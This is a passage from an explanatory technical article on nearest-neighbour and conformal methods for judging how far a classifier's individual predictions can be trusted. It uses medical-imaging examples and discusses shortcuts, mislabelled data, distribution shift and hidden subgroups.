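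Vellore and Jha found a large gap of this kind. They tested BERT-tiny, a small language model, on true-or-false questions, using a score based on distances between neighbours. The model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false", so its accuracy on those questions was 26.8%. Its average credibility on them was 0.576, not far below the 0.645 for questions whose correct answer was "true".

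The overall error rate barely reflected this because the guarantee is an average over all cases, so good results for one class can offset bad results for another. One remedy is to compare each possible label only with calibration cases that have that label. A lesion considered as a melanoma would then be compared only with melanomas. When Vellore and Jha tried this remedy, the lists included "false" much more often in cases where it was the correct answer, but they still fell short of the target at low error rates.

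Confidence is just as easy to misread. Papernot and McDaniel write that it indicates how likely a prediction is to be correct. Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, would expect 92% of predictions with 92% confidence to be right. The guarantee does not imply this. Five of the ten calibration lesions would get a confidence of 0.9, and the method would diagnose four of those five (80%) correctly.

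Shafer and Vovk explain that a figure such as 95% describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data, and may not be the right betting odds for a particular case afterwards. If "melanoma" and "mole" are the only possible diagnoses, a list containing both is certain to include the right answer, and an empty list is certain to be wrong. A procedure that is right 95% of the time can produce both kinds of list.

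### The original experiments

Papernot and McDaniel tested their method on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They used 75 neighbours at each layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. Using the neighbours' labels to make the predictions hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

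They then gave two of the networks inputs unlike their training data:

| Training images | Unfamiliar inputs | Average credibility | Average softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

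The paper's introduction summarises these results as a credibility below 10%, against 20% to 50% for softmax. The detailed results support this only for handwritten digits, but credibility was lower than the softmax probability in all four tests. Since the method ignores distance, credibility was probably lower because the neighbours of these strange inputs disagreed with one another, especially from one layer to the next. An unfamiliar input whose neighbours happened to agree would have scored well.

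The comparison somewhat favors credibility because the two scores use different scales. The softmax probability was above 0.8 for nearly all familiar images. Credibility is a ranking against the calibration set, so it spreads over a wide range even when every prediction is right. A low average on unfamiliar inputs is therefore less remarkable for credibility than it would be for softmax. A fairer test would be to set a threshold for each score that rejects the same share of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones each threshold rejects.

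Papernot and McDaniel drew reliability diagrams for familiar images, which group predictions by score and show the accuracy of each group. If a score can be read as a probability, predictions with a score of about 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, and the points lie on a straight line. The softmax diagrams looked closer to this line than the credibility diagrams. Papernot and McDaniel replied that almost all softmax scores were near the top of the scale, while credibility scores covered more of their range on difficult data such as the house numbers. But the straight line is the wrong standard for credibility, because credibility is not defined in terms of accuracy.

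Credibility did help find errors in the data. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for images where the method's prediction differed from the recorded label and had high credibility. The examples they show from the two datasets of digits were either plainly mislabelled, such as a 4 recorded as a 9, or ambiguous. They found no mislabelled traffic signs.

They also presented the method as a defence against images altered slightly to fool a network, but *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) describes an attack that defeats it with small changes to an image.

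Searching every layer takes a lot of memory, because early layers can produce tens of thousands of numbers for each image. *CONFINE* (Huang, Lala and Jha, 2024) tested the method on six datasets of images, text and medical sensor readings, and the method ran out of memory on five. On the sixth, which is used to detect COVID-19 from wearable sensor readings, its best accuracy was 96.41%, compared with 98.07% for the original network. This is a larger drop in accuracy than Papernot and McDaniel found.

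CONFINE keeps the calibration step but searches only one layer and uses the neighbours' distances. In one example, it misclassified an image of connective tissue around a bowel tumour, with a credibility of 0.045. With the error rate set to 0.005, its list contained two labels, "debris" and the true one. Huang and colleagues argue that a pathologist who saw such a low credibility and two labels would know to examine the image further. Vellore and Jha adapted CONFINE for language models and found that early and middle layers often worked better than the last one, perhaps because those layers keep distinctions that the final answer does not need.

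### Agreement in text classifiers

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to text but left out the comparison with a calibration set. Their score, conformity, is the percentage of neighbours across several layers that have the predicted label. They tested the method on six tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, with 75 neighbours at each layer. Its accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of the original networks.

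They describe storing the network's predictions as the labels of the training cases, whereas Papernot and McDaniel store the recorded labels. High agreement among recorded labels means that the answer was usually right for similar texts, but high agreement among predictions means only that the network gives similar texts the same answer.

Wallace and colleagues used conformity to measure how important words are. They removed one word from a review, found the neighbours again and recorded how far conformity dropped. The usual version of this test records the drop in softmax probability instead. In film reviews averaging about 20 words, the conformity test highlighted 3.65 words per review and the softmax test 5.79.

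A likely reason is that the share of agreeing neighbours changes only when a neighbour with one label replaces a neighbour with another. If a positive review lies deep inside a cluster of positive reviews, removing a minor word moves it slightly but leaves all its neighbours positive, so the word gets no importance, whereas any movement changes the softmax probability.

This made a difference for words whose meaning depends on context, such as "terribly", which is praise in "terribly charismatic". Wallace and colleagues put "terribly" in front of words such as "wonderful" in 66 positive examples and ranked all the words from most negative to most positive. With the softmax test, the average rank of "terribly" was 1.68, so it was usually the most negative word or nearly so. With conformity, its average rank was 7.9.

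The same insensitivity can hide words that matter. If a review expresses praise in four ways, removing any one changes little, so the test may highlight nothing. Wallace and colleagues judged the highlights mainly by whether they matched a human reading of the sentence, which does not show that they match the network's computation. The highlights also describe a classifier that predicts from the labels of neighbours, so they may not apply to the original network with its softmax output.

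They also tested a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had shown that some words in the dataset reveal the answer. Conformity ranked several of these words as highly important, and it ranked "nobody" first every time the word appeared in a contradiction. A developer could use these rankings to spot a network that has learned a shortcut.

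### Making the vote the prediction

Card and colleagues took a more direct approach by training the network to predict through a vote. Their deep weighted averaging classifier replaces the softmax layer with a weighted vote of all the training cases. The weight of each case depends on the distance *d* between its embedding and that of the new case:

$$w = e^{-d^2}, \qquad P(y) = \frac{\text{total weight of training cases with label } y}{\text{total weight of all training cases}}$$

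Training adjusts the network's embeddings so that cases with the same label end up close together and the vote gives the correct label. Each case is compared only with the others in its small training batch, which saves time. Training took about 50% longer than for an equivalent softmax network. Accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the softmax network's on eight of nine datasets of tables, images and text, and 1.4 points lower on the ninth, a dataset of forest cover types.

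The training cases and their weights fully explain how the vote produced the answer, but not why the network placed the new case near those training cases, as Card and colleagues acknowledge. The full list of cases may also be too long to read, since most predictions depended on a large share of the training set. A vote of only the ten nearest cases gave the same label as the full vote for 77% to 99% of new cases, depending on the dataset. A short list therefore summarises the vote well on some tasks and only roughly on others.

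Like the plain share of neighbours, the vote's probabilities can be high even when the neighbours are far away. Suppose the three nearest lesions are all melanomas and the rest of the archive is too far away to matter. The total weight of the three is about 1.1 if they are all at a distance of 1, and about 0.0004 if they are all at a distance of 3. The probability of melanoma is close to 100% either way, because dividing by the total weight cancels out the difference.

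Card and colleagues therefore propose a measure of nonconformity that skips the division and uses the negative of the total weight for each label, so less weight means a worse fit. A remote case then has high nonconformity with every label, and its credibility is low even if all its neighbours agree. On familiar images of clothing, the measure kept the error rate on target but produced slightly more lists with several labels than a measure based on probabilities. When they gave the clothing classifier handwritten digits, its probabilities were often high, but the credibility scores gave a more useful warning that the training data did not support its answers.

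Some predictions with low support were still correct. The classifier correctly identified a pair of wide-legged trousers whose nearest training images looked similar but had low weights. Most of the trousers in the training set had narrow legs, so the network had learned less about where to place wide ones.

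## How do distance and past errors enter the score?

Some scores use only the neighbours' labels. Others also use how far away the neighbours are, whether the network classified them correctly, or both.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest addition is a separate test of whether the archive contains anything close to the new case. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescaled every embedding to length one and measured the Euclidean distance from the new case to its *k*-th nearest stored case:

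$$r_k(x) = \left\lVert z - z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

Here *z* is the rescaled embedding of the new case and $z_{(k)}$ is that of its *k*-th nearest neighbour. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software treats the input as unfamiliar. Because the test uses the *k*-th neighbour and not the first, a single stray case in the archive cannot make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still uses this test and explains how to set the threshold. Suppose the skin clinic has 1,000 reference lesions and will accept false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. The software finds the distance from each reference lesion to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and uses the 950th smallest of these 1,000 distances as the threshold. This requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is useful because nobody can list in advance everything someone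 might photograph.

Sun and colleagues set their threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar images it also let through. They compared the test with the softmax probability and with an older distance measure that treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Some of the networks had contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of the same class together. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images that each test missed:

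| Familiar images | Training | Softmax | Distance to class clouds | Distance to *k*-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | – | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 67.0% | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | – | 63.2% | 38.5% |

The neighbour test makes no assumption about how the embeddings in a class are distributed. That may explain its advantage, since the embeddings failed a statistical test for a normal distribution. But much of the improvement came from the contrastive training. With standard training on ImageNet, the best rival method missed 56.5%, less than two percentage points more than the neighbour test.

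When the embeddings were not rescaled, the share of images the test missed on ImageNet rose by about 61 percentage points, to nearly all of them. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings, and two long embeddings can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so familiar images could look farther away than unfamiliar ones.

The test works best on inputs that differ greatly from the archive. When the network was trained contrastively on ImageNet, the test missed 16% of close-up images of textures but 59% of photographs of places. By analogy, the clinic should catch a tattoo more easily than a rare tumour that looks like a melanoma.

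False alarms can also outnumber genuine ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 20 of the clinic's next 1,000 lesions are of an unfamiliar kind, and the test performs as it did on ImageNet with contrastive training. It would flag about 12 of the 20 and raise false alarms on 49 of the other 980, so about one alarm in five would be genuine.

### The Trust Score

Distance to the archive does not show whether the network chose the right label. A lesion halfway between the melanomas and the moles may be close to both. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compared two distances:

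$$\text{Trust Score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest case of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest case of the predicted class}}$$

A score above 1 means that the nearest stored case has the predicted label. A score below 1 means that a case from another class is closer, so the network may be wrong. Before computing the distances, the software removes a chosen fraction of each class, starting with the cases whose neighbours are furthest away. Otherwise, one melanoma mislabelled as a mole could give a typical melanoma a very low score.

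Suppose the archive holds one melanoma and one mole, 8 units apart, and the network classifies four new lesions on the line through them as melanomas:

| Position of new lesion | Distance to melanoma | Distance to mole | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two, nearer the melanoma | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Between the two, nearer the mole | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Beyond the melanoma | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Far beyond the melanoma | 100 | 108 | 1.08 |

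The lesion just beyond the melanoma gets the same score as the one between the melanoma and the mole, although it is twice as far from each stored case. The most remote lesion is almost equally far from both, so its score is close to 1. A lesion halfway between the two would score 1. A score near 1 can therefore mean either that the case is ambiguous or that it is remote, and a doctor would probably want to respond differently to each.

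Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and reasonably well-separated classes, a classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the task when the score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. A high-scoring prediction can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier can make mistakes. If 40% of lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas and the rest are moles, the best possible classifier calls them all moles and is wrong 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues say that the score can predict when a classifier makes an unreasonable decision, but that their proof does not guarantee it can predict errors.

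The experiments ranked test cases by Trust Score and by the classifier's own confidence, then checked how often the classifier was right at each point in both rankings. The Trust Score did better than the classifier's confidence on five standard datasets with relatively few features, for neural networks and for two other kinds of classifier. On one of these datasets, its advantage shrank as the network became more accurate.

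The score gave little or no improvement on images. The result was essentially negative for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes that the network classified with 70.5% accuracy. Taking the embeddings from a different layer or compressing them to 20 numbers made little difference. The evidence for the Trust Score is therefore stronger for tables of measurements, such as blood test results, than for images like those the skin clinic would use.

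### Density and local fit

Neither of these scores uses the network's record on similar cases. *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) combines such a record with a test of distance. Its density principle requires the new case to resemble the training set, and its local fit principle requires the model to perform well on the most similar training cases. The paper demonstrates the approach on simulated data and on predictions of which intensive care patients would die in hospital.

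Both principles go back to Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), according to *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024), which applies them to weather forecasts. Its rule for local fit uses the model's errors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ on three training cases close to the new one. It marks a forecast as unreliable if

$$\frac{|e_1| + |e_2| + |e_3|}{3} \ge 2\,Q_{90}$$

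where $Q_{90}$ is the 90th percentile of all the training errors. If 90% of the training errors were below 1.5 degrees, for example, the limit would be 3 degrees. Errors of 2, 4 and 6 degrees on the three cases average 4, so the forecast would count as unreliable even if all three cases were very close.

For a classifier, the simplest equivalent is the share of neighbours that it classified correctly:

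$$\text{local accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ neighbours classified correctly}}{k}$$

If the neighbours come from the training set, this figure can be far too high. Held-out cases avoid this problem, but an archive usually has fewer of them, so the nearest ones are further away.

*RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the same research group later built to automate these checks. In a case study of multiple sclerosis, the predictions that the tool rated reliable were more accurate than the others. The ratings were associated with patients' sex, place of residence and eye symptoms. A hospital that sent doctors every prediction the tool rated unreliable would therefore do so more often for some groups of patients than for others.

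### Similarity, distance and magnitude

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) adds to the softmax formula the neighbours' labels, whether the network classified those neighbours correctly, and how far they are from the new case. Schmaltz works for Reexpress AI, which publishes the method's code, and the results below are his own.

The method adds a small trainable layer to an existing network, whose parameters stay fixed. The layer turns the network's internal numbers into a shorter embedding and computes a score for each class from it. The "magnitude" in the method's name refers to these scores, because a larger gap between them means the case is further from the decision boundary.

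Similarity, *q*, is a count. The software sorts the training cases by their distance from the new case, then counts from the nearest outwards. It stops at the first case that the network misclassified or whose label differs from the new prediction. If $\hat{y}$ is the new prediction, and $\hat{y}_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the predicted and recorded labels of the *i*-th nearest training case, then *q* is the largest number *m* for which

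$$\hat{y}_{(i)} = y_{(i)} = \hat{y} \quad \text{for every } i \le m$$

This formula is a shorter equivalent of the one in an earlier paper, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025).

The count depends on the order of the neighbours as well as their labels. Suppose the network predicts "melanoma" for a new lesion. Of the 50 lesions nearest to it, 48 are melanomas and two are moles, and the network classified all 50 correctly. If the moles are the furthest of the 50, *q* is 48. If one of them is the nearest, *q* is 0, even though 96% of the neighbours agree with the prediction in both cases. This makes the count very sensitive to conflicting cases close to the new one, but a single wrong label in the archive can also reduce it to zero.

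Distance, *d*, is a quantile between 0 and 1. The software measures how far the new case is from its nearest training case, then compares this with the same measurement for the calibration cases. It does so separately for each class and keeps the lowest result:

$$d = \min_{c}\left[\,1 - F_c(d_{\text{nearest}})\,\right]$$

$F_c$ is the share of calibration cases of class *c* that are closer to their nearest training case than the new case is to its own. $F_c$ leaves out calibration cases with a *q* of 0, which Schmaltz treats as out-of-distribution. If 10% of the calibration melanomas and 5% of the calibration moles are closer, *d* is the smaller of 0.90 and 0.95, which is 0.90. Despite its name, *d* is high when the new case is close to the training data. It is 0 when the new case is further from the training data than any calibration case was.

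Both numbers then change the softmax formula. For class scores $z_1$ to $z_C$, the probability of class *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_i}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}(2+q)^{\,d\,z_c}}$$

Ordinary softmax has the constant *e*, about 2.72, in place of 2 + *q*, and no *d*. Suppose a network gives melanoma a score of 2 and mole a score of 0. Ordinary softmax turns this into a probability of 0.88 for melanoma, however many similar cases there are. With a *q* of 98 and a *d* of 0.9, the top of the fraction is 100 to the power 1.8, or about 3,981. The bottom is 3,982, because anything to the power 0 is 1. The probability is 0.9997. Other values give very different results:

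| Similarity *q* | Distance *d* | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.9 | 0.9997 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 98 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Any | 0 | 0.50 |

The diagnosis is "melanoma" in every row except the last, where the two classes tie. The method changes how confident the answer is but not which class ranks first. The remote lesion surrounded by melanomas gets a probability close to 0.5 here because its *d* is close to 0, whereas Deep k-Nearest Neighbors gives it the highest possible credibility.

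Like credibility, these probabilities come from a formula, so only tests can show how often such predictions are right.

The software also trains the added layer with the new formula, except in the first pass through the training data, which uses ordinary softmax. After each pass, the software recalculates *q* and *d* for every training case, ignoring the case's match with itself. Schmaltz repeats the process with ten random splits of the data into training and calibration sets and keeps the version with the lowest error on its calibration set.

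When there are few comparable calibration cases, *d* is itself uncertain. Schmaltz recommends subtracting a margin from it in real applications:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here *n* is an estimate of how many calibration cases are comparable to the new one, and α is the level of accuracy the user wants. For 100 comparable cases and a level of 95%, the margin is 0.14. It would reduce a *d* of 0.9 to 0.76 and a *d* of 0.1 to 0, which leaves the two diagnoses tied. The experiments below do not use this correction.

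### The high-reliability region

Schmaltz designed the method for selective classification, in which a system answers only when a score passes a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. He wanted at least 95% of the accepted answers to be right for each true class and for each predicted class, not just overall.

To decide which cases to accept, the software first combines the evidence into a single number:

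$$q' = \min\left(q,\ (2+q)^{\,p}\right)$$

where *p* is the new formula's probability for the predicted class. For a *q* of 98 and a *d* of 0.9, *q′* is 98. If *d* falls to 0.1, *q′* falls to about 27. Many matching neighbours therefore count for much less when they are far away.

The software then raises the minimum *q′* step by step on the calibration set. At each step, it keeps only the cases that reach the minimum and finds, for each class, the probability threshold that 95% of its remaining cases meet. It stops when every class's threshold is at least 0.95. The cases that reach that minimum form the high-reliability region. This procedure adapts the class-by-class version of conformal prediction, although Schmaltz describes its assumptions as only approximately met. The method accepts a new prediction if its *q′* reaches the minimum and its probability reaches the threshold for the predicted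 class. If no minimum brings every threshold to at least 0.95, the method rejects every prediction.

In one experiment with film reviews, the minimum was 52.2. Because *q′* cannot exceed *q*, the method accepted a review only if the 53 nearest training reviews all had the predicted label and the network had classified all of them correctly.

### Tests on reviews, posts and statements

Schmaltz tested the method on two open language models, Phi-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, which are now well behind the leading models. Each model took a text and a yes-or-no question about it as input, and the added layer made the prediction from the model's internal numbers.

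The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Schmaltz used 18,000 reviews for training and calibration, then tested the system on 1,583 further reviews and 4,750 social media posts. The posts differ from reviews in topic, style and length, so they tested the system under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later given.

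The second task was to tell true statements from false ones. The 6,000 training and calibration statements came from templates, while the 245 test statements were written by a language model and labelled by people. This was also a shift, though a reader might not notice it.

The table compares the high-reliability region with a simpler rule, which uses a similar added layer with ordinary softmax and accepts any answer with a probability of at least 95%:

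| Test | Model | Region: accepted | Region: accuracy | Softmax: accepted | Softmax: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Phi-3.5 | 68% | 99% | 84% | 99% |
| Film reviews | Mixtral | 74% | 99% | 87% | 99% |
| Social media posts | Phi-3.5 | 1% | 100% | 9% | 85% |
| Social media posts | Mixtral | about 2% | 95% | 10% | 87% |
| True or false | Phi-3.5 | 12% | 100% | 41% | 87% |
| True or false | Mixtral | 0% | – | 42% | 89% |

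Softmax was the better choice on familiar reviews because it accepted more answers at the same accuracy. On shifted data, its accuracy fell well below the 95% target, and results for one class were worse than the overall figures showed. In the true-or-false test with Phi-3.5, only 40% of the answers softmax accepted on false statements were correct. The region avoided these errors by accepting very few answers.

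The two rules in the table use layers that Schmaltz trained separately, so some of the difference may come from the layers. Schmaltz also compared ordinary softmax and the new formula on the same layer, using Mixtral, the social media posts and a 95% threshold. Softmax accepted 91% of the answers, and 80% of those were right. The new formula, without the high-reliability region, accepted 8%, and 97% of those were right. Most of the caution therefore comes from *q* and *d*.

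Schmaltz also tested *d* without *q*. With Phi-3.5, this version accepted 54% of the film reviews, compared with 81% for the full formula at the same threshold. Both were 99% accurate. Counting correct neighbours thus let the system accept many correct answers that distance alone would have rejected.

For Mixtral on true-or-false statements, the software found no high-reliability region at the 95% level and rejected every statement. When Schmaltz lowered the level to 94%, it accepted 19% of the test statements, with an overall accuracy of 96%. Accuracy was lower, at 80%, on the accepted statements classified as false, but there were only about ten of these. Because a one-point change can have this much effect, it makes sense to check several levels before relying on one.

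### What abstention costs

A system that rejects everything makes no mistakes. When two methods both meet the accuracy target, Schmaltz therefore prefers the one that accepts more cases, but he would rather reject answers than accept ones that fall short of the target. Whether a user should agree depends on how harmful mistakes are and how many of the rejected answers were right.

Without any filtering, the layer on Phi-3.5 classified 88% of the social media posts correctly, which means about 570 errors in 4,750 posts. The high-reliability region accepted about 50 posts and left some 4,700 for a person to read, including more than 4,100 that the system had already classified correctly. Even a person who never made a mistake would have to check about eight posts to prevent one error. That much checking could be worthwhile for suspected melanomas but not for sorting comments about films.

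These figures also show that the method detected the shift but did not usefully separate right answers from wrong ones. Rejecting every text that looked like a social media post would have given almost the same result. The method was more selective on film reviews, but there too, roughly nine in ten of the answers it rejected were right.

Abstention can also remove one kind of answer. With Phi-3.5, the method accepted 12% of the statements, all of which were true, and classified them all correctly. A fact-checker could have used it to confirm some true statements but not to identify any false ones.

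To make rejection less absolute, Schmaltz suggests also searching for regions at lower levels, such as 90% and 85%, and assigning each case to the highest level it qualifies for. A reviewer could then start with the cases that qualify for none. He also points out that users can add labelled cases to the training archive without retraining the network, which changes *q* and *d* but not the predictions. If the skin clinic began to treat children, it could add their lesions as biopsy results arrived, and the method could accept more predictions for children where the network had been right about similar lesions.

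The added cases can have labels the network cannot predict. If the clinic stored a photograph of a tattoo, the count for a similar tattoo would stop at that photograph, because "tattoo" can never match a prediction of "melanoma" or "mole". Schmaltz did not compare this with the usual alternative of training the network with an extra class for unfamiliar inputs.

Schmaltz acknowledges that a change in what the labels mean cannot be detected from any archive of old cases. If pathologists adopted a stricter definition of melanoma, new lesions would look just like the old ones and have equally close neighbours. Both *q* and *d* would stay high even though some predictions would now be wrong.

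## Does strong support mean the prediction is right?

Support scores describe past patients, while the dermatologist needs to know about a new one. Suppose 48 of the 50 lesions nearest to a new lesion were melanomas. Concluding that the new lesion is probably a melanoma too takes four premises:

1. The embedding keeps the differences that matter for the diagnosis.
2. The stored labels are right.
3. The new patient comes from the same population as the stored ones.
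4. Lesions with similar embeddings have similar chances of being melanomas.

If all four premises are true, the share of melanomas among the neighbours is a fair estimate of the new lesion's chance of being a melanoma, though a rough one because 50 cases are a small sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, 48 melanomas in 50 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between 86% and 99.5%, and even 50 in 50 are consistent with a rate of 93%. The best possible support therefore makes the diagnosis very likely but not certain. If any of the premises is false, the true chance can be far lower, even though the 50 neighbours may look the same.

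### Lost differences and shortcuts

If a network gives a melanoma and a mole the same embedding, both have the same neighbours, and no score based on that embedding can tell them apart. If melanomas and moles are equally common at that point, about half the neighbours will be melanomas, and the dermatologist can see from the mixed labels that the prediction is uncertain. But if 49 in every 50 lesions there are moles, nearly all of the melanoma's neighbours will be moles, and the wrong prediction will have strong support.

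Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, mapped a network's embeddings of skin images and found a possible example of a wrong prediction with strong support. The network had called a malignant lesion benign with high confidence, and the lesion's embedding lay deep inside the benign cluster. They suggest that the lesion was of an under-represented type or was mislabeled.

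A network can also learn a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. One example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than untreated patients,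 who are the ones in danger.

The drains also affected which X-rays lay close together. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the pneumothorax cases into clusters by the network's internal features, 84% of the cases in a cluster with few errors had a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster with many. The search for similar cases uses the same embedding as the prediction. If the network misses an untreated pneumothorax, the nearest neighbours are therefore likely to include many healthy chests without drains, which would support the wrong answer.

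Hospitals can leave a similar mark on images of tissue, because laboratories stain and scan their slides differently. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured the effect on neighbours. They took ten general-purpose pathology models and 2,000 small images of tissue from five organs and five medical centres, and predicted each image's cancer type by a vote among its neighbours. When the vote was wrong for a breast or colon cancer image, they checked which centres the neighbours behind the wrong answer came from. All five centres had supplied images of these two cancers, so by chance one neighbour in five would come from the same centre as the new image. For a model called Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours that supported the wrong answer came from the same centre.

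Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, asked the same question about 20 models, using images of tumour and normal tissue. For each image, they compared the distance to the same kind of tissue from another hospital with the distance to the other kind of tissue from the same hospital. Depending on the model, the other kind of tissue from the same hospital was at least as close for 9% to 99% of the images.

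Yet a vote among neighbouring images distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy, averaged over the two tissue types. The very nearest images usually matched in both tissue type and hospital, so the hospital's effect on similarity did no harm. It can cause errors when a hospital has contributed few images of one type. If one hospital sent mostly tumours, a normal sample from there may have only that hospital's tumours nearby.

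### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors mostly weaken support. If the clinic had mislabelled 4% of its melanomas as moles, a typical group of 50 melanomas would have 48 labelled correctly. Errors that follow a pattern are more serious. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a public set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist's review showed that only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". If all 50 neighbours of a new X-ray had this disease, about 20 of them would be labelled "normal".

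A network trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative disease, compared with 0.91 overall. The disease is also hard to see, so the labels may not be the only cause of the lower score. But when the network and the archive get their labels from the same source, agreement between them is not independent evidence, because both can contain the same error.

Such sources are common. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the labels in ChestX-ray14, a widely used public collection of chest X-rays, came from radiology reports and that nobody verified them image by image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make the labels least reliable for minor conditions.

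### Patients from somewhere else

Biopsies give better labels, but doctors biopsy lesions that worry them, so an archive of biopsied lesions leaves out moles that nobody thought worth removing. The share of melanomas among the neighbours will therefore be too high for a patient at a routine check-up.

Strong support can be more misleading when images come from a new hospital. Bungert and colleagues trained a network on skin images from several sources and tested it on images from a cancer centre in New York. Some malignant lesions from the new centre fell deep inside the benign cluster. They were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, much like the benign ones. A neighbour search would probably have found many close, benign lesions for them, so neither the labels nor the distances would have indicated a problem.

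According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), distance tests catch extreme outliers but do poorly on subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images, even when those changes make the network less accurate. Such changes may barely affect the embedding, because training tends to make the network insensitive to them. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that distance-based detectors work well on varied collections of photographs but get worse when the training images are all of one kind, as in medical imaging.

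### Hidden subgroups

Two nearly identical images can require different diagnoses. A subtle hip fracture may appear as one thin line, while images of healthy hips differ in bone shape, posture and exposure. The nearest neighbours of a subtle fracture may therefore be healthy hips, even if the embedding encodes the line.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network that found 98.1% of hip fractures. A radiologist then divided the fractures into types. The network found 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total, and 91.1% of one type of fracture through the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13%. The dataset labelled all of them "fracture", so the network's overall results could not show these differences. An archive of past cases labelled the same way could not show them either. The network may have an excellent record on 50 similar fractures because 47 of them are easy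 to see, and that record would then be little evidence that it is right about a new patient whose fracture is hard to see.

### One patient, many groups

Hidden subgroups are part of an older puzzle about probability that philosophers call the reference class problem. A patient belongs to many groups at once, the groups have different outcome rates, and the data alone do not determine which rate applies. Suppose the new patient is 15 years old, and the clinic's archive contains these groups:

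| Group | Lesions | Melanomas | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 nearest lesions | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| The 500 nearest lesions | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| All lesions from patients under 18 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Patients under 18 among the 500 nearest | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The new patient belongs with every group in the table, and each rate is correct for its group. A common rule is to use the narrowest group with enough cases for a reliable rate, but this doesn't determine whether to use the 50 nearest lesions or the lesions of patients under 18, since both groups are narrow and neither contains the other. Their overlap can't provide a rate either, because none of the 50 nearest lesions came from a patient under 18. Widening the search to the 500 nearest lesions finds five such patients, which is still too few for a reliable rate.

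When the clinic chooses an embedding, a distance and *k* = 50, it also chooses the group of past cases whose rate the dermatologist will see. The support score does not show this choice. If the embedding comes from the photograph alone, the patient's age has no direct effect on which cases are in the group, although any doctor would consider age.

### Why an average guarantee does not cover each patient

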